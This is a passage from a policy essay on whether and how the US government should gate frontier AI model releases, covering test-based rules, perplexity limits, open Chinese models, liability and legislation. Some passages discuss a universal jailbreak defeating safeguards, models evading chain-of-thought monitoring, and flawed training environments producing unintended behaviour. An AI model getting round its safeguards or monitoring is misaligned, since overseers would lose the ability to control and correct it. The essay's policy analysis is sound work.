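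The test rule has a drawback too. When officials release a reliable model that most people distrust, they overrule the majority, some of whom may bear risks from a model they never use.

The case for deciding on test results depends on the tests being accurate. If they aren't, a test rule can do more damage than no rule at all. Suppose a pharmacist catches nine in ten of a model's errors while she distrusts it, but stops checking once it is certified. If the certifier was wrong and the model is no better than before, ten times as many errors reach patients.

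### A certificate of fitness for use

Under one version of the test-based view, a developer would have to show that a model does its legitimate work consistently before anyone could buy it, much as a car has to pass a roadworthiness inspection.

Cars mostly do one job, but a frontier model does thousands, and those jobs require very different levels of reliability. A model that makes a mistake in one case out of 100 may be excellent for sorting email but dangerous for calculating drug doses. A certificate would therefore need to name the use it covers. If officials set one standard for the whole model, they would have to either keep it off the market, even for sorting email, or approve it for calculating drug doses as well.

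A certificate for a named use could still help the organisations the government wants to supply. Executive Order 14409 directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, according to the Federal Register. A small hospital may have nobody who can tell a good repair from a bad one. A model's high score for finding software flaws would not measure how often it breaks a working system while trying to fix a flaw.

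The Federation of American Scientists aims more modestly to make the government's existing tests easier to believe. In its October proposal, Mingyan (Iris) Liu argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". She wants the Defense Department to have federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE, assess the standards for evaluating frontier models. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for government use.

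Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for "trusted partners", based on what an organisation does. Such criteria might have helped in the dispute over the South Korean telecommunications firm that Anthropic added to its Mythos list, by giving Anthropic and the administration at least a common text to argue about.

Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time and money, but she thinks both are manageable because these centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Their contracts also restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from the developers they would assess. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a centre that found fault with the NSA's benchmark would be criticising part of its own sponsor. The order currently provides for no outside assessor, so using one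 of these centres would still be an improvement.

Liu wants someone to check tests of hacking ability. This would not certify that a model is fit for use, because a model can do very well on those tests and still be unfit for most ordinary work.

### When a more reliable model is more dangerous

The other version of the test-based view considers only what a model could do in the wrong hands, not how useful it is. The order takes this approach, since its threshold depends on cyber capabilities alone. Some developers have similar rules. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. An assessor can test for this by asking novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, with and without the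 model, and measuring how much more often they succeed with it.

These two versions can lead to opposite decisions about the same improvement. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of attempts. At 99% per step, a model completes 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. This small improvement at each step turns an attack that usually fails into one that usually works. A hospital with a ten-step billing task would prefer the second model for the same reason.

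This calculation assumes that failures are random and that the attacker gets one try at each step. If he notices each failure and can repeat the step once, the weaker model fails a step only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. It then completes 90% of attacks, the same share as the stronger one. Unreliability therefore protects victims mainly when a failed step alerts them or uses up something the attacker cannot replace.

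Better safeguards have the opposite effect. Suppose each step needs a separate request to the 99% model, and the safeguards block one harmful request in five. Each step then succeeds about 79% of the time, and the whole attack about 10%. Even with these weak safeguards, the stronger model is less useful to the attacker than the weaker model without any. But this result depends on the safeguards failing independently. A universal jailbreak would defeat them at all ten steps and raise the attack's success rate back to about 90%. This is why it mattered a great deal in June whether Amazon's method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards was narrow or general.

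Better task reliability can thus strengthen the case for restricting a model, while better safeguard reliability weakens it. A single score that combined the two would be useless to a gatekeeper, because a rise could mean that the model had become either safer or more dangerous. It makes more sense to measure them separately, so that buyers could use a certificate of task reliability and officials could decide on release based on what an attacker could achieve with the safeguards in place. Under the order's threshold, a well-protected model and an unprotected one with the same hacking ability would both count as covered.

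Officials would also need tests that show when a model has crossed the threshold. In a call for research proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were not on track to do what governments and companies expected of them.

### Pachocki's yardstick and Kaplan's reply

In late 2026, scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about how to measure capability in order to limit it. They were discussing limits on development that companies would adopt themselves, before any decision about release. But a government that wanted to restrict models based on general capability would need a similar measure.

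OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had raised the problem in September. In *An Alien Mind* (2026) he called for mandatory safety standards for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also wrote that it was becoming harder to know exactly how capable a model is, partly because current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than others.

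In November, Pachocki suggested perplexity as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

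Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the negative of the average log probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next. Raising *e* to the power of the log-perplexity gives the perplexity. OpenAI published log-perplexities for its models on a sample of its own source code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7 if OpenAI used natural logarithms.

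Perplexity is attractive partly because it does not depend on anyone's choice of exam questions. There is also some evidence that it tracks ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed alike on a range of tasks if they had the same pretraining loss. Those models shared the same training text, tokenization and basic design, whereas competing companies' models differ in these respects.

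Using OpenAI's figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Outsiders had previously been unable to measure this change.

Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He had reported in September that OpenAI could rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less. In O'Neill's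 terms, his limit would stop developers when they can no longer check a model and would have to trust it.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea on November 30 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

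Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for doing well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks:

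| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's internal scores, but *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also attributes the large reasoning gains of o1, o3 and GPT-5 to reinforcement learning.

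Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. A developer could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, and so stay under the limit. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

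In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much a cap on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier. If that held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov stresses that it may not hold, especially if a cap left companies with no other way to improve their models.

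Comparing companies is also hard. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one company cuts the paragraph into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. Developers could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared text, but they would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

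Even a perfectly comparable perplexity figure would not measure reliability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity, because perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. The first is right 70% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 60%, for a perplexity of about 1.9. The second is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 99%, for a perplexity of about 2.5. The second model makes fewer mistakes but scores worse, because confident errors raise perplexity sharply.

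Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only basis for a limit. Perplexity would be an even worse basis for deciding on release, since customers and attackers use the finished model, after reinforcement learning and with its safeguards. It is still useful for showing how fast pretraining is improving, and Pachocki had asked for other measurements alongside it. Kaplan suggested measuring the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wanted outside auditors working inside the companies to verify the figures.

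### Who decides how much risk is too much

A better measure would still not settle where to set the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A company that stops at 0.70 is therefore choosing how much unknown danger to accept.

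Even when the dangers are well understood, tests alone cannot settle whether to release a model. Suppose testers establish that a release would lead to two additional serious attacks on hospitals next year and help defenders prevent 50 attacks on small businesses. Two officials could accept both figures and still disagree about the release, because one cares more about cancelled operations and the other about bankrupt shops. More tests might change the figures, but they could not determine how to weigh one harm against another.

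Test results are also uncertain, so someone has to decide what happens when they are inconclusive. Two officials can reach opposite decisions from the same report if one releases a model unless tests prove it dangerous and the other holds it back until tests prove it safe. When the Frontier Model Forum describes some risks as "intolerable", it is reporting developers' judgment about which risks other people should have to accept.

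Defenders of testing can reply that a trust rule needs a threshold too. Somebody would have to decide whether 51% or 70% of the public must trust a model, and what question pollsters should ask. Tests at least settle some of the facts, so people can argue about which risks to accept instead of whether the risks exist. That is a good reason to prefer a test rule to a trust rule. But somebody must still choose the test's threshold, and the democratic argument applies to that choice whether or not people trust AI.

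Altman and Brockman accept part of this, since they say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director makes a similar choice using a classified benchmark. Americans therefore have to trust the director's judgment about acceptable risk without the evidence that O'Neill thought people need to place their trust well.

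## The case against a government gate

Some critics oppose letting the NSA director or any other official choose an acceptable level of risk for everyone. They accept that many people distrust AI and that models make mistakes, but they deny that either fact justifies state control of release. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can avoid it, and a company that finds a model unreliable can limit it to tasks where mistakes do little harm. Models can also harm people who never chose to use them, such as the patients of a hacked hospital, but the critics think lawsuits, insurance and better security can deal with that harm. They say a gate would give officials power over what models output and would not stop people from downloading Chinese models.

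### Users, insurers and courts

Suppose a model gets one figure in every 10,000 wrong. In a club newsletter, an error might cost $50 to correct, so the expected cost is half a cent per figure. In a hospital that uses the model to calculate doses, the average error might do $200,000 of harm, or $20 per figure, and the hospital's insurer would charge accordingly. If a pharmacist who checks every dose catches nine errors in ten, the expected harm falls to $2, so the check is worth having if it costs less than $18 per dose. The hospital can pay for that check and the newsletter can go without it, and nobody in government has to decide whether the model is reliable enough.

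Buyers may also learn things that a central tester would miss. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation but did far worse in hospitals, where it missed two-thirds of cases. A government tester with similar data would probably have passed it. But hospitals had bought the tool, so the example does little to support leaving everything to buyers.

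In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) doubts that officials could certify a model as safe. Testers can estimate a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, but a language model receives an almost infinite range of requests, and even its developer cannot predict all its failures. Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, would rely on developers' concern for their reputations, backed by lawsuits. Each case would show which uses and design choices injure people, and industry standards could develop from the results. He points out that Anthropic held Mythos back without a government order.

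Lawsuits come after the harm, though. That may be tolerable for small, frequent injuries, because developers learn from the first few cases how to avoid the rest, but it works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a release carries a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that costs the country $1 trillion, and the developer is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is at most $100 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $200 million on a precaution that would eliminate the danger.

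Even when an attack is small, victims who never used the model would also have difficulty holding its developer liable. A hacked hospital would probably have to show which model the criminal used, and then persuade a court to blame the developer for someone else's crime. Just Security describes a two-step strategy in which the industry opposes new AI laws by saying that general law already covers AI, and then argues in court that it does not. If judges accept the second argument, Lyons's solution will also need new legislation.

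Compulsory insurance could fix part of this. Gabriel Weil has argued in the online magazine AI Frontiers that insurers, with their own capital at risk, are better judges of safety than auditors the developers choose. Insurers would need to price disasters that have never happened. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government already makes them do this for hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants the same for the most severe AI risks.

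The terrorism precedent is only partly encouraging. Congress set up the federal programme because insurers had withdrawn cover after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and taxpayers are still liable for the largest losses. If Lyons is right that nobody can estimate how likely a model is to fail, insurers will struggle to price the risk for the same reason officials struggle to test for it. Compulsory insurance is also in effect a gate, since a developer that no insurer would cover could not release its model, although the refusal would come from an insurer rather than an official.

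### Pressure on what models say

A company waiting for government approval earns nothing from its new model. Loesel (2026), an analyst at the James Madison Institute think tank, argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that this would let an administration extract concessions. Loesel imagines officials first demanding something few people would mind, such as guardrails against building cyberweapons. A later administration might ask the company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. It wouldn't need a censorship law, because a company losing money every day could guess which answers would speed up approval.

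Loesel cites China as a precedent. In 2022 its government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it required security assessments and registration for public generative AI services. According to Loesel, regulators then started to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model fitted "core socialist values", which turned a light registration scheme into a licence. The comparison is limited, since China was censoring its press and internet long before it registered any algorithm, and an American company can sue its government. But a lawsuit can last longer than a model stays at the frontier, so a company might well give in even if it expected to win.

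Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues that a model is more like a publication than a drug. American law punishes fraud and defamation after publication and generally does not make publishers ask for permission first. Lawyers call a permission requirement a prior restraint, and courts presume it unconstitutional.

Courts have not settled whether that presumption protects AI models. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a model's output is speech and warns that the government could otherwise dictate what that output must and must not include. It also reports that one of the first judges to consider the question was unconvinced that "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

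A limit on hacking ability should be easier to defend than a limit on opinions. The threshold in Trump's order depends on cyber capabilities, so it would treat a socialist chatbot and a libertarian one alike. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that regulating the contents of the documents that set out a model's values raises a First Amendment problem. Officials who kept to the cyber test would not need to regulate those documents. But outsiders cannot read the framework, so they cannot check whether officials are keeping to that test.

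Critics also have some American evidence, though it comes from a dispute over military contracts, not a model release. Anthropic told the government that its models were not safe for autonomous lethal weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* (Grossi, 2026) describes the designation as punishment for protected speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation.

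If Grossi is right, officials were willing to punish a developer for its views and needed no approval power to do it. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly argues that an administration needs only some legal tool, such as a supply-chain label or export controls, to retaliate against a company it dislikes. He thinks the risk is particularly high for AI because people use it to create expressive content. In the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases, Londoño complains of obscure standards and the threat of retaliation but does not report that anyone asked for a change in a model's opinions.

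This is a good argument for limiting what officials can do to AI companies in general, but a weaker one against a gate, because officials would still have the other tools without it.

### Chinese and open models

Castro also worries about delay. He notes that developers release new models every few months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. He wrote in May, before Trump's order set a limit of 30 days, so the aircraft comparison greatly exaggerates the delay under the current gate. But 30 days is still a long time if competitors are only a few months behind.

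Lyons adds that rich companies can afford a review more easily than start-ups can, and he notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman called for federal licensing in 2023. That advantage matters less if the gate applies only to the most capable models, since few start-ups can afford to build them.

Chinese companies release most of the best open models, and by late 2026 these were close behind the closed American ones:

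| Who measured | What they compared | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 3 | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |
| Barry, at Epoch AI | Cyber ability, with GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai, as the best open model | 6 to 7 months |
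| UK AISI, December 8 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long each open model came out after the first publicly available closed model to score as high on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, the numbers that make up the model, on November 4. Since Raschka counts from public release, a gate that delayed American models by 30 days would shorten this lead by 30 days even if Chinese developers worked no faster. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) both found a wider gap in hacking ability, which matters more for the order.

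Open models have become much better at hacking despite that gap. In July, AISI and CAISI tested the previous model, Kimi K3, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). By December, AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on its new cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that models attack. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open model to reach that level.

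On one small network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers did not need a jailbreak. The networks had no human defenders, and AISI cautioned that the results do not necessarily show that either model could break into a well-defended network.

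These results weaken the case for the June suspension. Less than five months after Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, the foreign intelligence services he was worried about could download a model that did about as well on the British tests, and no American company could monitor how they used it.

As first described, the August framework does nothing about this. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them. The process also depends on companies wanting to cooperate with the US government. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Qwen is Alibaba's family of models).

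The administration has also considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for any resulting security breaches. Another option is to put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence. Either measure might keep a Chinese model out of an American bank, but criminals abroad could still download it.

Restrictions at home could also send customers to Chinese developers. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that Chinese models will be an attractive backup for some uses. But he says that no other country comes close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration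 reconsider.

A gate may still delay attackers, even if it cannot stop them for good. AISI says the gap "gives advance notice" of what anyone will soon be able to download, and defenders can use those four to seven months to fix their systems. Closed models have also moved ahead again. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest range. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to catch up with today's closed ones in 2027.

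How much a gate helps also depends on how Chinese developers keep up. If they train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, delaying an American release may slow them too. If they would make the same progress without distillation, a 30-day hold uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the American lead in cyber ability. The hold is then worthwhile only if defenders have the model during those 30 days and use it.

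A gate on release also would not cover what developers do with models inside their own companies. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says many of the most worrying risks arise there. In remarks reproduced by the campaign group Encode, she argues that barriers to release would do nothing about those risks and would keep independent experts from accessing the most advanced models for longer. The order would give government testers early access to such models, but not the independent experts Toner has in mind.

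### Resilience instead of restriction

If attackers will get these abilities within months anyway, it may be better to work on making attacks fail. Castro argues that hospitals and utilities were running insecure code and leaving known flaws unrepaired long before Mythos. AI made those flaws easier to exploit, so he wants the government to focus on repairing them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, develop a broader version of this view. They announced a new research organisation, STABL, in November and set out the beliefs behind it. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want defences that do not depend on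 aligning every model or keeping it from people who would misuse it. They say resilience is the most neglected of these defences and "must become central".

Kapoor and colleagues value existing institutions as a source of stability but say these institutions need serious reform. If AI discovers drugs faster, for example, clinical trials that take years will hold up the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient, where some people would simply conclude that AI will change medicine slowly. They criticise both people who defend the status quo for its own sake and people, including some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep society safe.

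Their reasons for expecting gradual change are weakest in cybersecurity. They say AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to verify and much less at open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. But it is easy to verify whether a cyberattack worked, so hacking is among the tasks at which AI improves fastest. Criminals can also adopt new methods without the committee approval a hospital might need.

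Defenders may be falling behind. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard their systems against the risks. A resilience programme would therefore take time, because it would have to secure the new systems as well as the old ones.

A short, narrow gate can provide some of that time. Suppose a water company needs 90 days to repair the flaws that a new model can find, and attackers get past the model's safeguards ten days after its public release. If everyone gets the model at once, the company is exposed for 80 days. If its suppliers get the model 30 days before the public, it is exposed for 50. If the company has no head start but learns to make the repairs in 35 days, it is exposed for 25. With both the head start and faster repairs, it finishes five days before attackers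 get past the safeguards.

Project Glasswing worked on this principle before any government gate existed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, so their position is compatible with such a gate, but not with relying on one as the main defence. *Locked Down* argues that the security risks are real enough to make some government control inevitable. Leicht wants to divide that power among civilian agencies, Congress and outside bodies, so that it doesn't end up with the intelligence agencies or a few political appointees.

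### Who opposes every gate

Castro, Loesel and Lyons reject any requirement for government approval before release, even a well-designed one. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects more generally to far-reaching political control of AI. Castro and Loesel do support voluntary testing by CAISI so that the government knows what new models can do, and Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money. Loesel likes the idea of developers sharing models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which is close to what Trump's order describes on paper.

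*Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes how officials used their power in the June suspension of Anthropic's models. It judges the suspension by three standards: people should know the rules, they should know them in time to comply, and officials should act only where they have clear authority. Frazier thinks the administration fell short on the first two and doubts that export-control law gave it the authority it needed. He adds that if the models' cyber abilities justified the controls, other developers with similar models should have received letters too. A gate could in principle meet all these objections, and Frazier asks Congress to pass a framework for governing AI.

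Londoño would prefer no approval power at all, but if officials are going to hold models back anyway, he wants Congress to write down when they may do it and who can overrule them. He calls approval like the Food and Drug Administration's "deeply flawed", but he thinks the White House's informal version may be worse, because a formal agency would have to give reasons and hear appeals. In October, he largely welcomed a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers as a step towards self-regulation, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026). After the November elections, he hoped that the threat of a presidential veto would push a Congress eager to regulate towards a lighter law, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026).

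## The case for a gate bound by law and checked by outsiders

Adam Conner wants many of the same limits as Londoño, but he thinks officials may need the power to hold a model back. Conner runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that published his argument as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Conner accepts that the June action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that the president now controls releases in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. He imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election, but not the Democratic one. They could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family had invested.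 Conner does not claim that either has happened, but the secrecy would make both hard to detect.

People with different politics describe the system in similar terms. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it "de facto involuntary licensing" in June. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models, according to PYMNTS.

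Conner wants Congress to write rules for frontier models, which may include a clear but temporary power for the president to restrict one. Officials would have to disclose any restriction and defend it in court, whichever law they relied on, and Congress might be able to overrule them. These safeguards are meant to make the gatekeeper trustworthy. Conner doesn't expect them to end the public's distrust of AI, which he thinks also comes from fears about jobs.

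### What the law allows now

An executive order is an instruction from the president to officials. It cannot by itself require a private company to get a licence, because officials need a statute that gives them the power to impose that requirement. Executive Order 14409 invokes no such statute for its review of models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would immediately have blocked any mandatory permit scheme based on the order. If so, Trump gave up nothing when he disclaimed a licensing requirement.

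A voluntary scheme avoids this problem because, when a company agrees to delay a model, there may be no order for a judge to set aside. The same article suggests that large developers may like the arrangement because they help write the rules and choose the partners, which could shut out smaller competitors. It quotes advice from the law firm A&O Shearman that companies should approach agencies "proactively" if they want to become trusted partners. It also warns that making the process mandatory could entrench the leading firms further, so a statute would not automatically remove their advantage.

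If a company refuses, officials need a statute. In June they turned to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce has normally used the act to tell companies privately, by letter, that they need a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's earlier analysis of the Anthropic directive. It has sent many such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, usually naming particular customers. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries living in the United States.

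It is also unclear whether the statute covers a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers and answers users over the internet. Export usually means something leaves the country, but under the "deemed export" rules it can also mean a foreigner inside the United States receives controlled technology. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) cites a Harvard Law Review analysis which points out that when a foreigner prompts a model on an American server, the software stays where it is and the user receives only the answer.

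The government could reply that a foreign agent who can get a hosted model to write an attack does not need his own copy. That is a good reason for Congress to regulate hosted access, but it does not show that Congress did so in 2018.

Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued on June 23, arguing that no statute could support the directive. One candidate, the emergency economic powers law, excludes informational materials. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before officials decide matters of great economic and political importance. Rasser notes that this doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down Trump's emergency tariffs. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court may never have to decide whether the directive was lawful.

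Published weights are a more familiar target for export law because a file can cross a border, but the developer cannot take the file back. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Weights may also count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that unclear but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime.

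Congress could resolve much of this by specifying in law what officials may restrict and how. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* recommends holding export directives to the same standards as other AI rules, so that export control does not become a "black box."

### Measures between inaction and shutdown

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wants Congress to create a body that can evaluate security claims and to authorise officials to act on its findings. Officials would need the authority to avoid stretching laws written for other purposes, and they would need the evaluator because they could otherwise restrict a model without good evidence.

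He would build the evaluator out of CAISI and protect it with fixed terms for its leaders and secure funding. It would normally review a model for 30 days before release. If a serious threat came to light, it would have 72 hours for an emergency review. It could then impose a temporary order, but it would have to obtain independent validation and issue a written determination within 30 days. If it missed the deadline, the order would lapse. The remedy would depend on the problem:

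- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer might have to patch the model and monitor its use.
- If the model gave moderate help to people who misuse it, the developer might have to limit access and keep more detailed logs.
- If users could bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous capability, officials could restrict the model until the developer fixed the problem.
- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

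By Anthropic's account of what Amazon found in June, Fable 5 needed only a patch and some monitoring. If officials were right that the technique unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, a temporary restriction or an emergency order would have been appropriate. Rasser's scale cannot show which account was correct, but his emergency review would have required someone other than Amazon, Anthropic or a cabinet secretary to test the claim.

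Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because reviewers would check one claim against results from the earlier review. That assumes there are enough reviewers. He puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and he cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the gate would depend on the agency's capacity. Making models wait until the agency finishes would instead let an understaffed or hostile agency block a release by doing nothing. A deadline is the better choice if the main fear is abuse of power, but the agency then needs a large enough budget to meet it.

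### Two bills in the House

Members of the House introduced two bills in July 2026 that would give officials emergency powers over frontier models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the act came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

The FRONTIER Act would create an emergency brake and no routine gate. Developers would have to publish a report on a new model by the time they released it, but they would not have to wait for approval. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The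 incident must also be of a listed kind, such as an attack with a biological or cyber weapon. The procedure would work as follows:

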